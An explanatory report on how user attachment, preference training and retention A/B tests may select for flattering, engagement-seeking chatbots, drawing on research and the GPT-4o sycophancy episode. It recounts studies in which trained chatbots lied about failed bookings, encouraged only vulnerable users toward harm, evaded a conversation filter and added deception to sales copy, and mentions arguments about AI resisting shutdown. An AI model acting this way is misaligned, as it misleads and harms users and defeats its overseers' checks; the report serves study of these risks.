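# Selection pressure favouring AI models that users become attached to

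## What does it mean to say that AI models are selected?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Companies train many versions of such a model, release a few, and withdraw most of those within a year or two. Users have some influence over these decisions, because companies look at which answers people rate highly, whether they come back the next day and whether they keep paying, and hear complaints when they withdraw a model that people liked. Some users become attached to a particular model and grieve when the company withdraws it.

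Some writers on AI safety worry that if companies tend to release and keep the models people love, users' affection influences which models last, and a model can be lovable without being honest or safe. The reasoning is borrowed from evolutionary biology. A *selection pressure* here means any regular tendency for models with a given trait to be released, kept in service or imitated more often than models without it. Such a pressure requires somebody to choose between models, so it helps to know when in a model's life those choices happen.

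### From training to retirement

A model's development begins with pretraining. As the introductory essay *LLMs roleplay characters* explains, a developer trains a "base model" on an enormous amount of internet text until it can continue a passage. A base model has no settled manner and continues whatever text it is given, such as half a recipe.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages of training at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an over-flattering update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025. The company first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether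 answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's final behaviour.

A *candidate version* is one of several trained variants from which a developer chooses what to release. Even a single update involves many choices, because OpenAI's staff often test small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. OpenAI then tests the candidate on fixed sets of questions, has in-house experts try it out (staff call these sessions "vibe checks"), and runs safety evaluations that can block a launch. If the candidate still looks promising, the company runs an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares what they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

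Developers can keep changing a model after release. In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, OpenAI shipped five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, so the name "GPT-4o" referred to a series of somewhat different models.

The next stage is *retirement*, when a company removes a model from an app or ends outside developers' access to it. The usual reason is money. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes an explanation from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. Retirement can also be partial. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13 but stay for the time being in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers kept it inside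 their own customised chatbots until April 3.

### Weights, personas and the people who love them

A model's *weights* are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds to a given text. They are stored in files, so a company can undo a bad update by loading the older files. A *persona* is the character that a model presents in conversation. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes the language model as simulating a character, "the Assistant", whose traits strongly influence how the product behaves. Two successive models with different weights may present a similar persona, both answering as Claude in much the same tone.

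*Attachment* is an emotional bond with a model or persona that makes its loss distressing to the user. In *GPT-4o Is Not Just a Model to Me*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user called the model a sister and asked the company not to remove it. The user said a more advanced model would not be enough if it did not feel like her. Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist who spoke to Fortune (2026), finds such bonds unsurprising because humans evolved to form relationships and already form them with dogs.

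*Warmth* and *sycophancy* are easy to confuse. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she has failed an exam. A warm reply offers sympathy, and may then go through her mistakes. A sycophantic reply tells her what she would like to hear, agreeing without evidence that the examiner was unfair. Warmth is a matter of manner, whereas sycophancy makes a reply less accurate or harms the user's interests, whether the manner is warm or cool.

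A *misaligned* model is one disposed to act against the intentions of its developer or the interests of users and others. Often it does both, as when a coding model fakes a passing test. But a companion chatbot that makes a lonely person feel guilty about logging off may harm the user while serving its developer's commercial aims. The difference matters for selection because a developer has an obvious motive to remove models that act against its intentions, and a weaker one to remove models that are bad for customers who keep paying.

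### Three conditions for evolution

People have speculated about evolving machines for almost as long as there has been a theory of evolution. The novelist Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* in 1863. The current debate starts from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection.

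Lewontin first requires that individuals in a population differ. AI models do: candidate versions differ from one another, updates differ from the versions they replace, and rival companies' models differ from both.

Selection also requires differential survival, which means that some variants spread more widely or last longer than others. A company may release one candidate model to millions of users and never release another. One model may stay in service for years, and competitors may copy it. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft now focuses on Edge, a different browser that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

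The last requirement is inheritance, meaning that later individuals resemble earlier ones. (Hendrycks calls this "retention", but this report uses that word for the share of users who return after a day or a week.) Hendrycks points out that the theory needs only resemblance, so it doesn't matter that chatbots have no offspring. Developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments even when they train a model from scratch. In the process that OpenAI describes, inheritance is even more direct, because some of the "ideal responses" for a new model come from existing models.

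Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, a general description of how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, which contains no reference to genes. In its standard form:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is how much of the trait each model has, *w* is the number of successors that take after it, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a model and its successors. The covariance term measures selection, and is positive when models with more of the trait have more successors. The other term covers changes in the trait between a model and its successors, such as when a developer deliberately trains it out.

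Four imaginary models, with invented scores, show what this means for attachment.

| Model | Attachment it elicits | Alignment | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 2 |

If successors inherit the scores unchanged, average attachment rises from 5 to 6.5 in one generation. Average alignment stays at 5 because the loved models are, on average, as aligned as the rest. If D's alignment score were 2 instead, average alignment would fall from 4 to 3, even though nobody chose any model for being badly aligned. Biologists call this a *correlated response*, in which selecting for one trait changes another that tends to accompany it.

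So we learn little from the fact that AI models meet Lewontin's conditions. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make this objection to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, arguing that the conditions are minimal and that many ordinary markets satisfy them. What matters is which traits the selectors favour.

### Four things that can survive

A model can "survive" in several senses. It can survive *in service*, meaning that people can still use it. Its *weights* can survive in storage. Its *persona* can survive by reappearing in a different model. Its *traits*, such as a habit of praising every idea, can survive in successors or in competitors' products.

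A model can survive in one of these ways and not in the others. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, which leaves open the possibility of bringing a model back. But the promise applies whether or not users are attached to a model, so it creates no selection among released models, and people can't talk to a model whose weights are only in storage. Survival in service matters more for the worry about attachment, since it determines which models people talk to. The survival of traits may matter most, because traits can continue long after the original model is gone.

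### The argument, step by step

With these distinctions in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some models elicit more attachment than others.
2. Attached users return more often, and they protest when a company withdraws their model.
3. Return visits and protests affect which versions developers release, and which models they keep.
4. How much attachment a model elicits is no guide to whether it is aligned.
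5. So models that people love tend to persist, whether or not they are aligned.

The steps need different kinds of evidence. Experiments or usage records can test whether attached users come back. Much of the evidence that developers respond comes from their own accounts of their decisions. A company could measure return visits carefully and still base its decisions on price.

The fourth step makes the conclusion alarming, and it can be read in two ways. On the literal reading, which is all the argument as stated needs, attachment and alignment are unrelated, as in the table. Selection for attachment then does not affect alignment, which depends on other forces, and that is bad enough if those forces are weak. On a darker reading, some of what makes people attached, such as constant agreement, is itself a way of being misaligned with their interests, so the pressure reduces alignment. A more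 hopeful possibility is that people grow most attached to models that treat them honestly.

Selection doesn't require a model to want to survive or to know that anyone is choosing. Hendrycks makes this point about evolution in general, using the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives its ant host up a blade of grass to where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke has no malevolent intentions. Boudry and Friederich give a gentler example that is closer to attachment. Human taste explains the floppy ears of cocker spaniels, they say, so it is gratuitous to describe the dogs' genes as cleverly manipulating breeders into copying them by producing irresistibly cute dogs. A chatbot that people find endearing could spread in the same way.

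### From selfish machines to lovable ones

Hendrycks's main thesis is that competition among companies and militaries will favour AI agents that deceive, seek power and resist shutdown. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restated it a few months later. Hendrycks also sketched an early form of the attachment argument, which he offered as speculation. He listed sycophancy among the traits that might help an AI system spread, and thought training on human approval could encourage it. He also suggested that a system might make its operators depend on it for their wellbeing, so that switching it off would have drastic consequences, and that some systems may "take on human traits to appeal to our compassion".

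Boudry and Friederich's main reply is that AI development is more like the breeding of domestic animals than evolution in the wild. Blind natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but breeders can produce meek and obedient ones because they control which animals reproduce. Companies likewise control which models reach the market. Both philosophers accept that selection can operate on software as well as on living things, a point Boudry repeated in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). They doubt that it will favour selfishness while people do the choosing.

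This is a strong reply to Hendrycks but a much weaker one to the attachment argument, which is already about domestication. Spaniels became appealing because breeders liked appealing dogs. Boudry and Friederich recount that Darwin also recognised "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning to change it. Similarly, a company that keeps launching whichever version its users like best could make its models more lovable without anyone there deciding to do so.

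Boudry and Friederich's best evidence that markets can select for safety is aviation, where passengers wanted safe flights and airlines competed to provide them. The comparison is less reassuring for chatbots because a plane crash is hard to miss, whereas someone whose chatbot flatters her may never find out that it gave her bad advice.

### How much weight the claim should carry

The strongest version of the claim is that companies almost always keep models that hold users' engagement and retire those that don't. Some proponents in 2026 add a feedback loop. They argue that later models now learn from text that includes the story of users campaigning to save GPT-4o, so those models could learn that human loyalty protects a model, and signs of self-preservation should grow with each generation.

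User attachment does not guarantee that a model stays in service. GPT-4o had unusually devoted users, but OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT anyway. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company's reason was that only 0.1 percent of users still picked it on a given day. Intense attachment among a few people may affect such decisions less than mild preference among millions. However, the retirement doesn't show whether the model's traits persist in other models, and a single case cannot confirm or refute the predicted feedback loop.

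It is easier to defend the weaker claim that attachment is one of several influences, along with cost, capability, safety rules and competition, and that its strength may vary between decisions. *A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs* takes a similar view of AI identity. It lists selection for the ability to persist and spread alongside capability demands and convenience for users and developers. It calls these dynamics "currently comparatively weak" but predicts that they will compound.

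What happened to Claude Opus 3 fits the weaker claim rather well. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the loss to users who value a particular model among the downsides of retirement. Anthropic still retired Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. But The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company then exempted it from the full shutdown that older models usually get, partly because it was popular, and made no such commitment for later models.

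## How does training on users' reactions teach a model to please them?

People's reactions shape a chatbot during training, long before its developer has finished versions to choose between. The model writes several answers to a question, people judge them, and the training procedure makes the kind of answer they liked more likely. This process selects among answers within a single model and is repeated many thousands of times. If the judges slightly prefer answers that say they are right, the finished model can be far more agreeable than any of them would have asked for.

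### From comparisons to a score

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers usually start with a model that has learned to answer questions by imitating example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They have it write two or more answers to each of many prompts, and ask people which they prefer. Then, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues explain in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), they train a second model, called the reward model, on these choices to score answers roughly as the raters would. They use its scores to train the chatbot because a program can score millions of answers, far more than human raters could.

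A comparison shows which of two answers a rater liked better, but not how good either one was. To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score *r*, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater will prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

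The probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if A's score is higher by 1, and 88 percent if A's score is higher by 2. Developers adjust the reward model until its probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The comparisons do not record which answer was true, so accuracy affects the scores only as far as the raters noticed it and cared about it. The reward model must also score answers that no rater saw, using whatever the preferred answers had in common. That might be accuracy, a clear layout or agreement with the user.

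### How a small preference grows

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which it isn't. Before RLHF, the model corrects such users 80 percent of the time and agrees with them the other 20 percent. Of 100 raters who compare the two answers, 55 prefer the agreeable one, perhaps because it sounds friendlier or because they believe the claim too. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeable answer's score is therefore higher by the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2.

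The chatbot now trains to raise its average score. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, because otherwise training can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Call the strength of this penalty β. If training finds the best trade-off between score and penalty, then

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (55/45)^(1/β)

The old odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The table gives the result for several strengths of penalty.

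| Penalty (β) | Agreeable wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row, and only the penalty changes. With a weak penalty, even a slight majority preference for agreement produces a chatbot that almost always agrees.

Best-of-N sampling is a cheaper method that leaves the chatbot's weights alone. The company has the chatbot draft several replies and sends the user the one with the highest score, so the size of the preference for agreeable replies makes no difference. If one draft in five is agreeable, the user will receive an agreeable reply 59 percent of the time with four drafts and 97 percent of the time with sixteen.

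The same training can also make agreeable answers less common. If 55 raters had preferred the correction, a β of 0.1 would have cut the agreeable answers from 20 percent to about 3 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on which way raters lean, and on which subjects.

### Which way raters lean

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train its models. They used GPT-4 to label how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model, of the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen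 by more than about six percentage points, so the 55 percent preference in the worked example is realistic.

A second test used 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, released in 2023, scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually polished, because each was the best of 4,096 drafts.

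Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, such as praising an argument more when the user claimed to like it. But some kinds decreased when Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling on an earlier model. A likely reason is that the reward model rewarded both agreement and truth, which conflicted more in some situations than in others.

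Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with somebody who is right is not sycophancy. They graded over 40,000 examples from three datasets for how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5 percent of the time, less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time, and equally agreeable in the rest. That is a gap of 10.6 points in favour of agreement. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset that samples people in five countries to capture diverse values. When the user was right, the preferred answer was often the more agreeable one.

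When users made invalid claims about morals or their dealings with other people, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while in Community Alignment the gap was slightly negative. This exception matters for the attachment argument because, of the three groups, the Arena voters are most like ordinary users reacting to answers to their own questions. The two answers usually came from different models and could have differed in ways other than agreeableness. Still, the result suggests that paid raters' choices may not reliably predict what a company will get when it trains on its customers' votes.

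Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question in *Don't Blame The Preferences* whether raters are the main source of sycophancy. They studied three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the copies trained only to imitate example answers scored at least 92 percent as high as the copies also trained on preferences. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and left it level or lowered it in the other five.

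This is good evidence against the simple explanation that an honest model becomes a flatterer because raters enjoy flattery. But larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizeable share of the example answers, so raters' preferences may still have influenced the model indirectly. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in their model before reinforcement learning began, and they noted that a reward model that strongly penalised it should have removed it. Preference training may therefore matter mainly because it fails to remove sycophancy that is already there.

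### Rewarding replies that keep people talking

A company with many users can observe what they do instead of asking paid raters to judge answers. Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In an early experiment, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained reward models on records of these conversations (*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, 2023). One predicted whether the user would keep talking after a given reply, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button for a different one, and the last whether both would happen.

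Chai used best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score. The chatbot's weights never changed, so it was not being trained on engagement. The model had six billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and it had been trained on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it dull.

Chai ran an A/B test on new users for thirty days. The table shows how each version changed conversation length and day-30 retention, relative to the same chatbot with no reward model.

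| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first and last versions is unlikely to be chance. The version that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back. "Engagement" therefore covers at least two targets, and a company that selects for one may get little of the other.

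Users' behaviour was also a better guide than their ratings. Chai asked users to rate some replies, and 84 percent of the ratings were four stars out of four. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings barely changed conversation length.

The experiment is valuable because it had real users, but it has serious gaps. Irvine and colleagues report only relative changes in retention, so we don't know how many people came back. The preprint is a draft with some numbers missing. Its abstract claims that conversations were up to 70 percent longer, but the largest increase in its results is about 54 percent, partly because of a switch to a different chatbot. Most importantly for the attachment argument, the team didn't measure whether the winning replies were more flattering or less honest, or whether users grew attached. A weak model writes many incoherent replies, and filtering those out could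 bring people back without any flattery.

The Chai team hoped to go further and keep retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations. The developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, also optimised it explicitly for engagement, as Knox, Bradford and colleagues note in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025).

### Finding the users on whom it works

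Training a model's weights on users' reactions can teach it behaviour that it would almost never have produced before. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users because they thought an experiment on real people would be very expensive and might be unethical.

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, another language model played the users and gave some replies a thumbs up and others a thumbs down. Training made the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely, and the updated chatbot went into the next round. The method needs only ratings of individual replies, which chatbot companies get from their users for free, rather than comparisons between replies.

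Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users who heard about the error tended to give a thumbs down, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or hurt somebody, and approved when they got it, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with even the most extreme opinions.

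Probably few users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated this scenario with a population in which only 2 percent of users could be won over this way. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the others sensible advice.

A chatbot pleases the most users by encouraging only those who respond well to encouragement. If that is two users in a hundred, encouraging everyone puts off the other ninety-eight, while encouraging nobody loses the two. The chatbot can treat the two groups differently because conversations contain clues about which group a user belongs to. In the main experiment the clues were fairly blatant, since the vulnerable users came with descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But the result also held when the descriptions did not present them as gullible. Training requires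 only some detectable difference between users that goes along with a different reaction.

Training on users' reactions can teach a model tricks that work only on certain users. This is less of a danger with paid raters, because the model normally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so training rewards only the tricks that work on raters in general.

Williams and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. In some runs, these examples made up three quarters of the data. The chatbot kept encouraging vulnerable users, but its scores on public safety tests improved, which is arguably worse than no effect. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem, since models that had learned to target 2 percent of users looked no different from the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

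They also had a second language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking scenario, however, the chatbot stopped lying about its success but learned a subtler way to avoid a thumbs down, which the second model missed. It began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

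### Competing for an audience

A developer may also train a model to beat rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the winning message. In one version of the experiment, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

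The table gives the results for that version. "Extra wins" is how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50 percent. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to contain misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other two tasks).

| Task | Model | Extra wins (points) | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
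| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone. The product description didn't mention silicone, and the simulated customers had no way to check.

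The abstract makes these results sound more dramatic than they are. Its most striking figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, refers to Qwen's social media posts, where the rate rose from under 2 percent to nearly 5 percent. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs gains from one model or training method with harms from another. Some results don't fit the idea that success comes with more deception. Llama won more social media contests while its disinformation fell, and Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won almost no extra customers.

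El and Zou checked one result with human participants, who chose between product descriptions that Llama had written before and after training. They picked the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. The simulated customers had picked it 55.9 percent of the time, so they were a very good stand-in for people on this task. The check covered only how attractive the descriptions were. The participants did not receive the products, whereas real customers who receive a watch case made of the wrong material may complain or return it.

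### From experiments to commercial chatbots

The percentages in these experiments shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT or Claude. Williams and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected problem behaviour, and designed simulated users who rewarded it. They concede that one scenario, in which users tried something harmful and then enjoyed it, was unrealistic. The models in both simulation studies were small, mostly with about eight billion parameters. Williams and colleagues saw the same behaviour emerge in a model with 27 billion parameters, so larger models aren't obviously safer, but that model is still far from the frontier. They expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. When they trained on longer conversations, of up to ten turns, the training was unstable and harm did not rise much.

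Williams and colleagues cite some support from a study with real people, conducted by Wen and others at about the same time. In that study, RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

The most important difference is that these experiments rewarded one thing, whereas a commercial developer combines several rewards. In the Great Wall example, raters score the agreeable wrong answer 0.2 higher than the correction. If the developer adds a bonus of 0.3 for being correct, the correction leads by 0.1, and training with β at 0.05 cuts the share of agreeable answers from 20 percent to about 3. With a bonus of only 0.15, the agreeable answer leads by 0.05, and its share rises to about 41 percent instead. A modest change in the mix of rewards can therefore reverse the direction of training. This helps explain how OpenAI could produce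 its over-flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 after adding users' thumbs-up data to its rewards.

A bonus for correctness also requires a person or program that can identify the correct answer. This is feasible for arithmetic and computer code, but much harder for a question such as whether to forgive a friend, where it may take months to find out if the advice was good. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training then relies instead on whatever signal is plentiful and immediate, such as approval or engagement. They report no new experiment. If they are right, approval has the most influence in personal conversations, which are probably also where most attachment forms.

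In OLMo 3, one of the models Yang and colleagues studied, agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during a final training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, so those rewards evidently did not prevent the model from deferring to users on matters of opinion. Developers can also replace human raters with AI judges, but the judges' instructions may reintroduce the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against scoring rules that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than under rules that played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, whereas some randomly chosen values raised the rate and others lowered it.

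Commercial chatbots may also supply the clues needed for targeting, since some keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points, without further training. A company that trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users with such profiles would be giving its model a description of each user and a record of what that user rewards, as the simulated experiment did.

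## How do retention tests decide which version is released?

After training, a company has several finished models and no obvious way to rank them, because one may be better at mathematics and another more pleasant to talk to. Consumer software companies usually choose between versions with an A/B test, and chatbot developers now do the same.

### The test as a gate

The company randomly assigns users to the current model or the candidate, then compares retention in the two groups after some days. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the model. If the candidate retains more users, the company releases it to everyone. Otherwise, the company drops it or sends it back for more work.

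Which version is released depends largely on how the company defines "better". If a candidate gives more correct answers but slightly fewer people come back the next day, a company will release it if it judges by accuracy but not if it judges by retention. Retention is a tempting measure because it is easy to count and closely tied to revenue, while it is much harder to find out whether an answer helped somebody.

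At OpenAI the A/B test comes after the safety evaluations, so users' reactions only affect the choice among candidates that have passed. The evaluations rule out some bad models, but a trait they don't measure can still vary among the candidates, and if it brings people back, the A/B test will favour it.

### Selection without training

One AI safety researcher argued in late 2025 that a retention gate resembles a step of reinforcement learning. In a very simple form of reinforcement learning, each of the model's answers earns a reward of 1 or 0. Training makes the answers that earned 1 more likely, and those that earned 0 have no effect. An A/B test selects in a similar way among changes to the whole model, because the company keeps a change if retention goes up and otherwise discards it.

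The engineers may not have been trying to improve retention. They may have changed the training data to improve the model's coding and accidentally made it a little more flattering. If the flattery brings people back, the change passes the test, and the next update starts from a more flattering model.

A developer can also raise retention by making a model more useful, but there are easier ways. A model can avoid correcting people, or end each answer with another question. It can make up an answer when it doesn't have one, so that the user has no reason to try a competitor. It can encourage people to treat it as a friend. In a test that counts return visits, these tricks get the same credit as a real improvement.

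The comparison with reinforcement learning is weak in some respects. Reinforcement learning uses many thousands of rewards to adjust the model's weights, while an A/B test only evaluates a change that engineers have already made. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among five candidates at most 2.3 bits. If OpenAI had chosen each of GPT-4o's five major updates in its first year from five candidates, the tests would have contributed fewer than 12 bits in total. The researcher accepted this point and doubted that A/B tests had played a major role in shaping models up to then.

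But the number of rounds may be growing. OpenAI announced about five updates to ChatGPT in October 2025. A month earlier, it had bought Statsig, which makes software for running A/B tests, and given its founder a senior technical job.

Measurements are also noisy, and people can overrule the results. The effect of noise is easy to calculate.

### How far a few rounds can push

Suppose a company has five candidate versions whose true retention follows a normal distribution. If the company measures retention perfectly and always releases the one with the highest retention, the released version will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the average candidate.

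Real measurements include luck. If *s* is the standard deviation of the true differences, *m* is the standard deviation of the measurement errors, and *e* is the expected lead of the best candidate under perfect measurement (1.16 for five candidates), then

expected gain = *e* × *s*² / √(*s*² + *m*²)

When luck varies as much as the true differences, this formula divides the gain by √2, leaving 0.82 standard deviations. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of candidates.

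| Candidates | Gain with perfect measurement | Gain with equal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 |

Even with a noisy test, choosing the top-scoring version gives about 70 percent of the gain that a perfectly accurate test would. If the candidates' true daily return rates have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, choosing the top scorer of five adds about 0.4 percentage points to the return rate. Five such rounds would add about 2 points if each new batch varies as much as the last and the gains add up.

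Flattery could rise with retention, as a correlated response. If the correlation between flattery and true retention among the candidates is 0.3, each noisy round makes the released model about 0.25 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. If the correlation is −0.3, the same tests would make it less flattering by the same amount. We can't tell from this arithmetic which correlation is closer to the truth.

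### What an average hides

A company that wants to detect small differences needs large groups. Suppose half of users return on a given day, and the company wants to detect a rise to 50.5 percent. By the usual standards, a test should have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The number of users needed in each group is then roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.005²

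or about 160,000. This is easy for a big company. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so both groups together would have made up less than a tenth of one percent of them.

Suppose the new version seriously harms 0.07 percent of its users, the share in whom OpenAI later saw possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a group of 160,000, that is about 112 people. If half of them would normally have returned and all of them now stay away, the group's return rate falls by 0.035 percentage points. The difference between two such groups typically varies by about 0.18 points by chance alone, so nobody looking at the average would notice the drop.

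The harm could even count in the candidate's favour. A man who becomes convinced that a chatbot is revealing the secrets of the universe to him may well come back every day. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes people who came back daily, for many hours at a time, with devastating consequences. If all 112 people in the example behaved this way, the return rate would rise by 0.035 points.

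A company has to look for these users to find them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a model passing a release gate that should have stopped it. OpenAI published two accounts of it within about a week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others only anonymously. The accounts agree on most points but differ on how clearly anyone foresaw the problem.

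OpenAI combined several intended improvements to ChatGPT, including better use of its memory, fresher data, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many versions with slightly different recipes and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One version, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI has published only part of this. In its second account, OpenAI says that users who tried the new model seemed to like it and lists "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure, but it gives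 no return rate.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a "vibe check". A member told the reporters that the team had judged HH to be off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a different account. It says that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style, and that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing, and OpenAI concedes that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But they give different impressions of whether the company overrode its own experts' warning about a problem they had named, as the employees say,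 or failed to act on a vague feeling.

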